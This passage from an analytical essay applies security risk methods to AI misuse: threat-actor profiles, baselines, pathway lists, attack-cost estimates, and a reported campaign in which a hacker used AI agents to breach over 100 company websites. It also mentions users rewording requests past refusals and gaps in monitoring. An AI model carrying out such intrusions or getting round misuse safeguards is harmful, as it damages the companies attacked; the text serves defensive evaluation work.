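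Critics replied in 2011 that the attacker acts on his own information, which may differ greatly from the defender's. The burglar may have been on the roof last week and found the skylight rusted shut. Even perfectly calibrated experts could then give the owner a misleading probability, because they don't know what the burglar found. The critics suggested looking for defences that work reasonably well across a range of assumptions about what attackers know.

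A *decision tree* can represent the attacker's side. It can have the same branches as an event tree, but wherever the attacker has a choice, the analyst works out which option best serves the attacker's aims. The analyst still assigns probabilities to matters of chance, such as whether an alarm works. Game-theoretic models add the defender's choice. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox and colleagues, who recommend two-level models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. In the office building example, the defender would use the right-hand column of the table and buy the skylight.

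These models also require the analyst to know what the attacker wants and what he can see. A burglar who has never noticed the skylight won't choose it, even if it is the best way in. Ezell also objected that the critics' toy examples did not prove that their methods would scale up to real terrorism problems. The critics replied that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. As far as I can tell from the logic of the exchange, both are right, because a small example can show that fixed probabilities mislead without showing that anyone can build a good game-theoretic model of bioterrorism.

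### Cox's objection to multiplying the averages

Many American methods for protecting infrastructure used a simpler formula, in which risk equals threat (the probability of an attack) times vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) times consequence (the loss if it does). Cox (2008) argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that such methods can fail to direct money to where it would reduce risk most. One reason is that the three quantities are often correlated, and multiplying separate estimates doesn't account for the correlation.

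A hypothetical example with two buildings shows how this can reverse a ranking. Each building contains a painting worth $100,000. At the first, a guard works every other night and stops every burglary, but every attempt succeeds when the guard is away. A burglar who watches the building comes only on unguarded nights, and on 20% of those. Averaged over all nights, the threat is 10% and the vulnerability is 50%, which gives a risk of $5,000 a night. At the second building, the threat is 10% and the vulnerability is 70% every night, which gives a risk of $7,000. An analyst using the formula would protect the second building first. But the first actually loses an average of $10,000 a night, because the burglar comes only when the guard is away.

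The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) called it "philosophically suitable" to treat risk as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequences. This is compatible with Cox's objection, because the three variables in a function can depend on one another. In the example, the analyst can account for this dependence by calculating the risk separately for guarded and unguarded nights before averaging.

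### What carries over to AI misuse

The design basis threat carries over well to frontier AI. A developer can write down which threat actors it means to stop, why it has left others out, and at what level of threat it expects governments to take over. The rule against leaving out threats because existing defences already stop them is particularly useful. If a developer left novices off its list because its filters stop them, someone might later relax the filters because no listed threat required them.

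Any safeguard that depends on monitoring needs timely detection. An AI company that reviews suspicious conversations once a day may catch a user only after he has copied the answer he needed, the same problem as with the strongroom alarm. The faster model in AISI's network test typically finished in less than a day, so a daily review could come too late to stop an attack at that speed. With an open-weight model, which people can download and run on their own machines, the developer usually can neither detect misuse nor stop it. The uneven effect of saved time also matters for evaluations, because a model that makes an attack 10% faster could be harmless or could defeat a defence completely, depending on how much time the defenders had to spare.

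Analysis of nuclear site security relies on a perimeter, and AI misuse has no equivalent. Anyone who wants the material inside a nuclear site has to cross its layers of security, so an analyst with a good floor plan can list the routes and find the weakest. A person misusing AI can switch to another company's model, download one, use a search engine or hire somebody, so the easiest pathway on the analyst's list may be much harder than one that nobody listed. Any calculation of where attackers would go when a developer blocks one pathway therefore has to include alternatives that the developer doesn't control.

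Nuclear analysts can also measure much of what they need. They can time how long a door resists a crowbar and test a sensor repeatedly, and Sandia's instructors insist on site-specific values. An AI evaluator can similarly measure how often a model refuses a fixed set of requests, but users can reword their requests, and the company may replace the model within months. Many of the steps that take place away from the computer have no comparable measurements. The committee's complaint about excessive detail applies here, since an analyst who splits a poorly understood pathway into thirty steps has to guess a value for each one.

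A sensible approach is to use probabilities for things that don't respond to the defender, such as whether an experiment fails, and to treat the attacker's route as a choice. Fraud is a partial exception, because there are enough cases to estimate how often offenders use each method, at least until defences change. For rarer harms, an evaluator could rank pathways twice, once assuming attackers keep to their past habits and once assuming they choose the best option available. If the same pathway comes first in both rankings, the evaluator can start testing it without settling the argument between Ezell and his critics.

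## Setting the outcome, the threat actor and the baseline, then listing pathways

An analyst needs a list of pathways before ranking them, whether by attackers' past habits or by their best available option. The list depends on which harm the analyst decides to count, who is trying to cause it, and what that person could already do without the AI model. It makes sense to settle these in that order, because the harm narrows down which actors are worth considering, and the actor determines which existing tools belong in the baseline.

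### The harm and its threshold

SaferAI, a research group that builds quantitative models of AI risk, measures the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks in dollars of economic damage per year. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, chose dollars for simplicity, although cyberattacks can also do psychological and physical harm and may even kill people. A single unit lets an analyst add up and compare different kinds of attack, but dollars suit some attacks better than others. A company hit by ransomware can work out what it paid and how much business it lost. SaferAI also models espionage by states, where nobody can put a reliable price on stolen defence secrets.

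*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives several million deaths as an example of a catastrophe. An analyst who used that threshold would leave out an attack that killed a thousand people. The paper also separates an event, such as the release of a biological agent, from its consequence, which is injury and death. The threshold should apply to the consequence, because some releases might hurt nobody.

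Which pathways make the list also depends on whether the threshold applies to each incident or to a year's total. Suppose 40,000 frauds a year cost their victims $10,000 each, or $400 million in total, while an attack on a power grid would cost $10 billion and has a 1% chance of happening in any year, for an average of $100 million a year (all figures are invented). Fraud does four times as much expected annual damage, but a threshold of $1 billion per incident would exclude it. A per-incident threshold can therefore rule out cheap, high-volume pathways before anyone has estimated how much they cost to carry out.

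A threshold can also limit either the total risk or the increase that a model causes. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) set out a structured argument that a hypothetical developer could use to show that its AI assistant is safe enough to release. The developer has to keep expected harm below a threshold, *T*. They write in one place that the assistant must not pose risk above the threshold and in another that it must not increase risk above it, but they calculate the increase. The difference matters for harms that already occur, such as fraud. If fraud already causes $400 million in losses a year, a developer could keep the increase below $50 million but not the total.

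### One harm, two actors

Suppose a developer wants to list the ways of stealing at least $100,000 from a medium-sized company. It considers a lone fraudster with no hacking skills and a gang of five who already know how to break into networks. These are invented costs per success:

| Pathway | Lone fraudster | Gang of five |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as a supplier and get invoices paid | $6,000 | $6,000 |
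| Bribe an employee to help | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Break into the network and demand a ransom | $90,000 | $4,000 |

Ransom ranks last for the fraudster, who would have to hire a hacker, and first for the gang. An AI model that halved the cost of breaking in would save the gang $2,000 per success, but the fraudster would still pose as a supplier. A model that halved the cost of posing as a supplier would help both and give the gang a reason to switch to that method. The developer has to decide which actor it is more worried about before it can decide which capability to test first.

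Changing the harm threshold also affects the two lists differently. If the developer raised it to $1 million, posing as a supplier would probably drop off both lists, since few medium-sized companies would pay out that much without noticing. The gang's cheapest pathway would stay the same, but the fraudster's would now be bribery.

### Ways of describing an actor

For cyberattacks, many analysts use a scale of *operational capacity* that the American research organisation RAND devised for a report on protecting AI models from theft. It has five levels:

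- OC1: amateur attempts.
- OC2: opportunistic efforts by professionals.
- OC3: operations by cybercrime syndicates, and threats from insiders.
- OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions.
- OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable of those institutions.

RAND attaches resources to each level. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a typical OC2 operation as one person who is proficient in information security and has a few weeks, personal equipment and up to $10,000. Strictly, the scale grades operations rather than people, since a state agency can also run a cheap operation. SaferAI applies it to actors by defining an OC3 actor as one whose operations go no higher than OC3. The scale is less useful for actors with uneven resources, because skill, money and time all rise together from one level to the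 next. The amateur with cash in the burglary example therefore has no obvious place on it.

Clymer and colleagues concentrate on a single actor, a *novice* who works alone, has little or no relevant experience and has less than $30,000 to spend. They define an *attempt* as the novice spending more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. They use these definitions to estimate how the novice's chance of success grows with the time he spends.

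A definition this narrow is easy to test against, but it leaves a lot out. The safety case therefore needs a separate claim that the assistant can add to the risk only by helping novices along one specified pathway. Unless the developer can support that claim, a reassuring result for novices does not show that the risk from experts and organised groups is low. The two-week minimum is presumably meant to exclude people who aren't serious, but read literally, it also excludes a novice who succeeds in ten days because the model is so helpful.

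Zhang's taxonomy is more flexible. It is intended mainly for developers of open-weight models, who cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. An analyst places the actor on a scale for each of six attributes:

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication with AI | Types prompts into an existing interface | Expands what anyone can do with AI |
| Prior knowledge of the domain | None | Intuitive mastery |
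| Organisation | One person or a small cluster | Institution with 100 or more members |
| Infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Money | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time | Under 24 hours | More than six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and the other five attributes have five each, which makes 12,500 possible profiles. Nobody would evaluate a model against all of them, but an analyst who has to fill in all six attributes will notice if one is missing.

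Some tiers have better evidence than others. For money, Zhang draws on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. That also suggests the safety case's $30,000 limit is a reasonable order of magnitude. The evidence for the time bands is weaker because it combines data on how long terrorists in the United States planned their attacks with data on how long intruders stayed inside computer networks before detection. These are different phases of different crimes, and Zhang treats them only as rough proxies.

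Two example profiles show why the extra detail is useful. One is a radicalised researcher with graduate training in microbiology, who works alone with access to a university laboratory, has less than $1,000 and can wait for months. The other is a group of five criminals with moderate funds and rented infrastructure who want money within a week. Zhang recommends different tests for the two, although both could be described as "moderately capable". The researcher already has the relevant knowledge, so evaluators should test whether the model helps an expert with planning. The criminals know little about their targets, so testing whether the model can supply that knowledge is more useful.

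The same profiles also show that the tiers are hard to apply consistently. Zhang places the criminals in the infrastructure tier for actors who own and control their equipment, although this group rents it. Two analysts could easily place the same group in different tiers, so they should publish their description of the group along with the scores.

The six attributes cover what an actor can do but not its aims. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary guidance from the American standards agency, partly fills this gap by advising developers to consider what malicious actors want, how willing they are to act and how many there may be. The number of actors matters because ten thousand fraudsters who each have a 1% chance of success will do more damage than five who each have a 90% chance, if every success costs the victims the same.

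The guidance, also known as AI 800-1, is still a draft. NIST published the second and current version in January 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the comment period closed that March and lists no final version.

### When nobody names the actor

Developers' safety policies are often vague about which threat actors they cover. Zhang collected every description of a threat actor in the chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) domain and the cyber domain from the policies that twelve frontier developers had published by April 2026. Magic, which makes AI coding tools, was unusually specific, describing a talented computer-science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms.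 Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no particular actor for either CBRN or cyber. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have mostly published no such policies, though they have the least control over what happens after release.

Without a named actor, evaluators have no principled way to choose the settings of a test. Zhang gives the number of tries allowed as one example. Suppose a model completes a task on 5% of independent tries. With five tries it succeeds at least once about 23% of the time, and with a hundred tries more than 99% of the time. An evaluator could report either figure accurately. The higher figure is closer to the risk if the actor can keep trying without expense or detection, but an intruder likely to set off an alarm on the second try may not get even five tries.

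The choice of human participants raises the same problem. If one developer measures uplift with second-year biology students and another with postdoctoral researchers, their results can differ even when their models are identical. In Zhang's words, each is "measuring a delta against a different zero." Developers don't have to agree on which actor matters most, but if they state their assumptions, a reader can at least see that the two results measure uplift for different actors.

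Several policies also include a commitment to realistic testing. Microsoft's, for instance, calls for testers to account for the resources available to attackers, but outsiders can check whether they do only if they know which attackers Microsoft means. The relevant attackers may also vary within one capability. NIST points out that a criminal organisation and a state could use automated discovery of software flaws differently, so this capability should appear in at least two *threat profiles*, NIST's term for descriptions of who might misuse a model and how.

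### A baseline that moves

The chosen actor's baseline includes search engines, ordinary software, hired help and every AI model except the one under evaluation. NIST tells developers to account for existing models and other digital tools when they estimate a new model's *marginal risk*, the risk it adds. It also warns that malicious actors may already have tools that serve them better than a foundation model.

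Open-weight models are the part of the baseline that changes fastest. In July 2026, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put their lag behind the best closed models at four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI had measured for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The strongest open-weight model at the time was the Chinese GLM-5.2, released in June. On 70 short cyber tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On simulated networks where a model has to carry out a long attack from beginning to end, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months before GLM-5.2.

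AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence, because it has fewer of them than short tasks, and they had no active defenders. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The figures cover cyber capabilities only, and an evaluator shouldn't borrow them for biology. (For AI capabilities in general, UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave a gap of four to eight months, based on outside data.)

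The lag is also weak evidence of how soon open-weight models will match the large jump in cyber capability that AISI saw in two closed models in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a later test by AISI and its American counterpart. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, beat GLM-5.2 but was far behind the leading American models on offensive cyber tasks. The lag in months hasn't necessarily grown, because a model only a few months behind can score much lower when the leaders have just improved sharply.

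The baseline can also get cheaper without getting more capable. UK AISI calculated that, on tasks both models solved every time, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker limited mainly by money may care more about this price difference than about which model is best.

Large trials with human participants can take months, as Vaccaro and colleagues note. If downloadable models continue to lag closed ones by four to seven months, then by the time a trial of a closed model ends, people may be able to download one about as good. The trial would still have measured the uplift from such a model over a search engine alone, but the developer could no longer use the result to judge what withholding its own model achieves.

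Some actors benefit more than others from open-weight models, which is another reason to choose the actor first. Running a large model privately takes equipment and some skill, so a novice who only knows how to use a chatbot may have to rely on a service whose operator may be watching. The baseline can also get worse for attackers when defenders fix weaknesses that attackers used to exploit.

Analysts also disagree about which AI tools belong in the baseline. Clymer and colleagues remove only the assistant being assessed, so their baseline still includes rival models. SaferAI's baseline includes no useful AI. Murray and colleagues assume that any model available to attackers in the baseline would fail even the easiest of the study's benchmark tasks, and most of their baseline statistics cover a period before attackers commonly used AI.

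Suppose criminals would commit 100 frauds a month without AI, 150 with the models already available, and 160 after a new model is released. By the safety case's method, the new model adds 10 frauds a month, which is the figure a developer needs when deciding whether to release it. By SaferAI's method, AI as a whole adds 60 a month, which is the figure a government needs when deciding how much to spend on fraud prevention.

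Using only the smaller figure can hide a large total increase, because each released model becomes part of the baseline for the next. If five developers in turn release models that each add 10 frauds a month, each developer can truthfully report a small increase, but by the end there are 50 more frauds a month. Evaluators can guard against this by reporting uplift against both the tools available today and a baseline with a fixed date.

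### Crossing actors, targets and attacks

After making these choices, the analyst can start listing pathways. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes SaferAI's method, which combines every type of actor with every type of target and every type of attack (the *vector*). For cyberattacks, it uses RAND's five levels of actor, government lists of critical infrastructure sectors and a published set of attack types, which gives 560 combinations. The paper doesn't show the multiplication, but the total matches the product of the five levels, the sixteen sectors on the American list and the seven attack types in Google DeepMind's work.

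Such a grid is useful because it produces combinations nobody would have thought of, but it also produces many that make no sense, such as hobbyists attacking well-guarded defence targets. SaferAI shortens the list by asking whether each combination has been common, whether it is plausible, and whether AI would make much difference to it.

In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues also merge sectors with similar weaknesses, remove near-duplicates and replace some of the attack types. Phishing, for example, is only one step of an attack, whereas they need whole sequences that end in harm. They finish with nine scenarios:

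| Level | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing for money |
| OC2 | Data theft and extortion with purchased passwords; breaking in to sell the access |
| OC3 | Denial of service; ransomware against a small company; ransomware against a large company |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure facility; sabotage of a large one |
| OC5 | Espionage |

The nine scenarios are a manageable number and cover all five levels. They include a pair of ransomware scenarios and a pair of sabotage scenarios so that the study can examine whether AI helps attackers take on larger and better-defended targets.

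### What the cuts remove

The plausibility rule is the riskiest of SaferAI's three for this purpose. Murray and colleagues remove attacks on critical infrastructure by OC1 hobbyists because hobbyists generally can't carry them out. That is a fair description of the baseline, but an evaluator needs to find out whether a new model changes it. If a model raised a hobbyist's chance of success from zero to 5%, the pathway might deserve to rank first, but this rule would have removed it before anyone tested it. The paired scenarios don't solve the problem, because each pair keeps the same level of attacker and changes only the size of the target.

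Pruning by history has a similar effect on pathways that nobody has tried. SaferAI knows this, and Murray and colleagues deliberately include "a few novel aspects" and look for scenarios that only AI makes possible. But they give no rule for how many to include or how to choose them, so how well this protects untried pathways depends on the imagination of the people listing them.

The third rule keeps only scenarios where the analysts expect AI to help noticeably. This is sensible if the aim is to study AI's contribution, but the analysts have to guess the answer before measuring it. It also makes it less surprising that current AI increased the estimated risk in seven of the study's nine scenarios. Since the analysts chose the nine partly because they expected AI to help, seven out of nine is not an estimate of the share of all cyberattacks that AI makes worse.

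The more serious problem for a ranking is that this rule removes cheap pathways that work well without AI. Suppose the lone fraudster's list has a fourth pathway, which nobody has tried yet, in which AI agents hold thousands of convincing telephone conversations with company staff at the same time. Pruning by history removes the telephone calls, and pruning by AI relevance removes bribery. That leaves posing as a supplier and the ransom, which he can't afford.

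Suppose the developer blocks the use of its model for posing as a supplier, and this raises the fraudster's cost per success by that method from $6,000 to $25,000. He can instead bribe an employee for $20,000, so his cost rises by $14,000. The shortened list omits bribery and has no other option cheaper than $25,000, so an analyst using it would put the increase at $19,000. If bribery cost $7,000, the safeguard would raise his cost by only $1,000, but the analyst's estimate would still be $19,000.

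Sorting the combinations would be better than deleting them. Pathways that pass all three rules go forward for detailed estimates. Those that AI hardly affects stay on the list with a rough cost estimate, because attackers may switch to them, but they don't need months of model testing. New or apparently impossible pathways go on a watch list, each with a note of the step that currently stops the attacker, and evaluators check that step whenever a stronger model appears.

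This takes little extra work and gives developers much of what NIST asks them to record about their threat profiles: the list itself, how they chose the profiles and judged the coverage adequate, and how they will update the list. Someone who disagrees with a cut can then find the reason for it and dispute it.

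## Estimating what each step costs the attacker

A detailed estimate for a pathway requires working out the attacker's cost at each step. That cost consists of money, time, skilled labour and the risk of being caught. Only money is already in dollars, so comparing two pathways usually means converting the other three, and each conversion loses some information.

### One-off costs, running costs and time

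Suppose the burglar pays $2,000 for lock-picking lessons and then $200 for each attempt (these figures are invented too). A single attempt would cost him $2,200, but if he made twenty, each would cost $300 on average. The analyst therefore needs to know how many attempts the attacker is planning to work out the cost of each one.

*Business Model of a Botnet* (2018) similarly divides the costs of running a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, into acquiring malicious software, spreading it and maintaining the network. The paper also shows how one-off costs can distort an estimate. The security researcher Charlie Miller had estimated that attacking much of the digital infrastructure of the United States would cost tens of millions of dollars, and the paper scales this down to $3.11 million a year for the Netherlands. Infecting fewer machines should cost less, but writing the software costs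 about the same however small the target country is, and the paper acknowledges that Miller's fixed and managerial costs would not carry over.

Hours of work and elapsed time need separate entries. An AI agent that runs overnight uses none of the attacker's working hours, but defenders still have that night to notice it.

### What a wage leaves out

The usual way to price skilled labour is to multiply the hours by a wage. If the attacker hires help, the wage is what the helper charges. If he does the work himself, it is what he could have earned elsewhere, so a week spent on the same task costs a well-paid engineer much more than it costs a teenager.

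An analyst who uses a wage to price a step also assumes that the attacker can find someone to hire. The amateur with cash was going to pay $4,000 to have the back door opened, but he may not know any criminals, and anyone he hires could report or blackmail him. If he can't find anyone, no dollar figure is right, because he can't use the back door until he learns to open it himself. An analyst should therefore record the skill a step requires as well as its price.

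Using an AI model also takes some skill, which a cost estimate that included only the subscription would miss. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* notes that some non-technical users may still find it daunting to install and run Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, though this barrier is falling quickly. However, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), who analysed 832 accounts as part of Anthropic's investigations into attackers' use of AI, question whether an attacker's technical sophistication shows how much risk they pose.

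### Pricing the risk of arrest

Analysts can price the risk of arrest by multiplying the chance of being caught by the loss that would follow. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) does this for a business that tries to knock a competitor's online services offline. It uses expert judgement to estimate a 0.2% chance of detection per attempt. If detected, the attacker loses an average of €2.43 million, including €1.5 million from a temporary ban on operating and €550,000 in damage to its reputation. The risk adds about €4,900 to the cost of a single attempt. Over thirty attempts, the chance of detection rises to nearly 6% and the expected loss to about €140,000.

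Most of that loss applies only to an attacker with a business to lose. A lone fraudster has none, a state's hackers may be out of reach of the victim's courts, and a terrorist who expects to die in the attack may not care about arrest, so each threat actor needs a separate figure. Even then, the average can mislead. A company could budget for a €4,900 fee, but it actually faces a one-in-500 chance of something close to ruin, and some attackers who would pay the fee would not take that risk.

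Detection can also affect feasibility. In the tables of *Game-Theoretic Model and Experimental Investigation of Cyber Wargaming* (2018), several defences that make detection more likely add no hours to the attacker's work but lower his probability of success. Lowering that probability makes sense when an alarm stops the attempt, but a burglar caught a week after he leaves with the painting has already completed the pathway, and his punishment is a cost. One alarm can have both effects, so the analyst should enter the failed theft once, under feasibility, and the prison sentence once, under cost.

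A cost estimate should be published with its parts next to the total, so that readers who would use a different wage or penalty can redo the sum. Those who care about novices can look at the skill requirement and ignore the dollar figure.

### From cost per attempt to cost per success

The feasibility of an attempt is the probability *p* that it succeeds. An attacker needs 1/*p* attempts on average to succeed once, so the average cost per success is the cost of one attempt divided by *p*.

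*Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) lets analysts split attack costs by phase, where each phase must succeed before the next can begin. An attacker who fails early doesn't pay for the later phases, so the average cost of a three-phase attempt is *c*₁ + *p*₁*c*₂ + *p*₁*p*₂*c*₃, where each *c* is the cost of a phase and each *p* is its chance of success given that the earlier phases succeeded. Dividing this by *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ gives the cost per success.

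Suppose a burglar pays $100 to scout a building and $900 to try to break in. If scouting finds a usable weakness 20% of the time and the break-in then works 50% of the time, an average attempt costs $280 and the cost per success is $2,800. If the two probabilities are swapped, the overall feasibility is still 10%, but the burglar pays for more failed break-ins, and the cost per success rises to $5,500. An analyst who assumed the burglar pays for both steps every time would get $10,000 in either case.

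Cost per success is most useful when the attacker has many targets and can keep trying, as in most fraud. It can be badly misleading when he can't. The burglar's cost per success of $3,700 covers about 18 attempts, but he wants one painting and has one free night, so he can only buy a 5.5% chance for $200. Even 18 independent attempts would leave him with a 36% chance of getting nothing.

Dividing expected spending by the chance of success can hide the risk of getting caught. Suppose the burglar can return as often as he likes, but each failed attempt has a 30% chance of ending in arrest, after which he makes no more. He then has only a 16% chance of ever getting the painting. He also makes fewer attempts, about three on average, so he spends about $590. Dividing $590 by 16% gives roughly $3,700, the same as without the risk of arrest, although he now goes to prison five times out of six.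 Adding the cost of prison would raise this figure, but an analyst should report the 16% as well.

### How Google DeepMind priced thirteen attacks

Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed published attempt to estimate the cost of each phase of a cyberattack for AI evaluation, in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They argue that the main cyber risk from frontier AI is that it could sharply reduce the time, money or expertise needed for phases that used to require a lot of it. To track this, they propose using a set of typical attacks, similar to the basket of goods that statisticians use to measure inflation.

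Rodriguez and colleagues chose seven attack types: phishing, malware, denial of service, interception of communications, attacks on previously unknown software flaws, and two kinds of attack on websites. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI. Their sources included more than 12,000 records of attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which Google's Threat Intelligence Group had catalogued. These records are evidence of what attackers tried to do with AI, but not of how much the AI helped or what the attacks cost.

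They then looked for bottlenecks, first in detailed reconstructions of attacks by the security firm Mandiant and then through a survey. The survey covered thirteen attacks since 2010 that had caused, or could have caused, exceptional harm, including the Stuxnet sabotage of 2010, the WannaCry ransomware of 2017 and the theft of data from the credit agency Equifax the same year. Ten offensive-security experts at Google each took two of the attacks and estimated the days of work and direct expenses needed to replicate each phase. They assumed that the attacker was a Google security expert of median skill, working without AI tools.

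The experts gave ranges and rated their own confidence. Seven attacks had two estimators each, who could revise their figures after reading each other's reasoning. The other six had one estimator each, who received anonymous feedback from a second expert. Rodriguez and colleagues converted the days of work into dollars at a salary of $500,000 a year. They called a phase a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources.

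| Phase | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck | Average share of resources | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.94% | $206,700 |
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.20% | $44,800 |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.60% | $525,000 |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.82% | $19,300 |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.30% | $15,800 |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.40% | $17,300 |
| Installation | 2 | 3.20% | $8,300 |

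Weaponization takes the largest average share of the attacker's total cost. In an attack with exactly these shares, a model that made weaponization free would cut the total by 36%, while one that made installation free would cut it by 3%. This is a good reason to test whether a model can help with weaponization before testing whether it can help with installation.

Actions on objectives has the highest average cost, though, at more than twice the figure for weaponization. Nearly all of that cost comes from one case, the SolarWinds espionage campaign of 2020. Without SolarWinds, the phase's average cost falls from $525,000 to $16,500, less than the table's figure for command and control, while its average share falls only from 17.60% to 11.00%. The share changes less because every attack counts equally toward it, whereas the most expensive attack largely determines the average in dollars.

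Rodriguez and colleagues describe the figures as averages over the attacks in which a phase was a bottleneck. That can't be right for the shares, because four of them are below 10%, the minimum for a bottleneck. The seven shares also add up to about 100%, which suggests that they cover all thirteen attacks. If the dollar averages do too, SolarWinds alone accounts for about $6.6 million of spending on actions on objectives, or roughly thirteen years of work at Google's assumed salary. Giving the median and listing the thirteen attacks separately would be more informative than reporting a mean with and without the outlier.

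### Weaknesses in the survey

The survey's thirteen attacks all had exceptional impact, so cheap attacks are under-represented, and an evaluator shouldn't assume that an ordinary invoice fraud or a raid on a small web shop has the same bottlenecks. Even within the sample, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the costs of major data breaches were spread more evenly across the phases than those of other attacks.

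The sample also consists of famous attacks whose methods are now known. The experts received detailed descriptions of what the attackers did and achieved in each phase, so they estimated the cost of a plan that had already worked. The original attackers also had to pay for ideas that failed and targets they couldn't break into. The survey includes no success probabilities, so nobody can calculate a cost per success from it.

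All ten experts also worked for one employer, so they probably share assumptions about which tools are available and how long tasks take. Their agreement after reading each other's estimates is weak evidence that an outsider would agree. Criminals and intelligence officers might divide their time quite differently.

The $500,000 salary matters less when comparing phases that consist entirely of labour, since a lower wage would reduce all their costs in proportion. It matters more when one phase takes labour and another takes equipment. Suppose an attack needs twenty days of programming and $10,000 of hardware. At $2,000 a day, roughly the rate for a $500,000 salary, the hardware is 20% of the cost. At $200 a day, it is 71%. An AI model that did the programming would therefore save the Google expert 80% of his costs, but would save the low-paid attacker only 29%.

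The 10% rule sets a low threshold as well. If an attack's costs were spread evenly over seven phases, each would account for about 14%, and all seven would count as bottlenecks. The rule also doesn't account for the chance of failure. A step at which nine out of ten attackers fail, like the burglar's strongroom, could make up less than 10% of the cost and go untested.

### From bottlenecks to test scores

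Rodriguez and colleagues next used 50 private hacking challenges from Pattern Labs, an outside company. Each challenge tested a skill needed for at least one bottleneck. A model had to find a hidden piece of text in a simulated system using at most 30 commands. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50: both of the most basic challenges, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. It often made small errors in its commands or kept trying minor variations on an idea that had failed.

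Rodriguez and colleagues judged that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. That finding is out of date, since later models have taken over AISI's entire simulated network. The method could remain useful, but the published results do not include the framework's last step, a "cost differential score" showing how much a model would save an attacker. They give solve rates and a colour-coded chart of potential savings. To turn solve rates into savings, evaluators would have to record how long a person takes on the same challenge, what the model's attempts cost, and how much human work remains after the model has finished.

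### A campaign at $50 a breach

The survey doesn't include attacks at the other end of the price range. Reuters' *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into the websites of more than 100 companies and left almost all of the work to AI agents. The evidence comes from the security company NorForge. In *Inside Cairn* (2026), its researcher Snorre Fagerland describes finding more than twenty apparently malicious control panels open on the internet. They belonged to users of Cairn, a free program that coordinates AI agents. Fourteen of the panels, with over 1,100 attack projects, appeared to belong to the most active group, which seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems to make money from them later.

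The full Reuters text, carried in NDTV's *How A Chinese-Speaking Hacker Used AI Agents To Breach Over 100 Companies*, gives Fagerland's estimate that the campaign used about $5,000 worth of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models. For 100 breaches, that is $50 each. A Russian summary of NorForge's findings, *ИИ-агенты взломали более 100 сайтов компаний* (2026), gives an average of about $5 per task, including failed and abandoned ones, and a success rate of about 10%, which also works out to $50 per breach. The agents tried more than 1,200 sites, so the campaign's totals imply roughly $4 per site and an 8% success rate, close to the summary's figures given how rough these estimates are.

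Both calculations start from Fagerland's estimates, so they don't independently confirm each other. TechRadar's *Chinese hacker hits over 100 company websites using AI agents* notes that the $50 figure does not come from a confirmed bill. The 10% figure is an average across groups of attackers who had different tasks.

The $50 also covers only the AI, not servers, the work of setting up Cairn and preparing a list of shops, or the operator's time. Suppose the operator spent 100 hours on the campaign. At $20 an hour, the cost per breach would rise to $70, and at Google's $500,000 a year, or about $250 an hour, it would rise to $300. Nobody has published the hours, so the true cost could be several times $50. Even $300 is tiny compared with the costs in the Google survey, although those attacks achieved far more.

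The risk of being caught is also missing, and this operator doesn't seem to have been careful to avoid it. Fagerland could watch the attacks because the panels had no password protection.

A larger omission is everything that happens after the breach. The agents' task was to gain control of a website, which is an intermediate step for an attacker who wants money. Reuters could not establish to what extent the breaches led to data theft. The farm-equipment maker Deere told Reuters it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and the appliance company SharkNinja said the affected site held only product support information. If the operator eventually made money from one breach in twenty, each of those would have cost $1,000 in tokens, plus the cost of collecting and laundering the proceeds.

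The campaign also had no comparison group, so the $50 doesn't measure how much the agents saved. The Ritz Herald points out that the weaknesses were types security specialists have known about for years, so ordinary scanning software might have found some of them for less.

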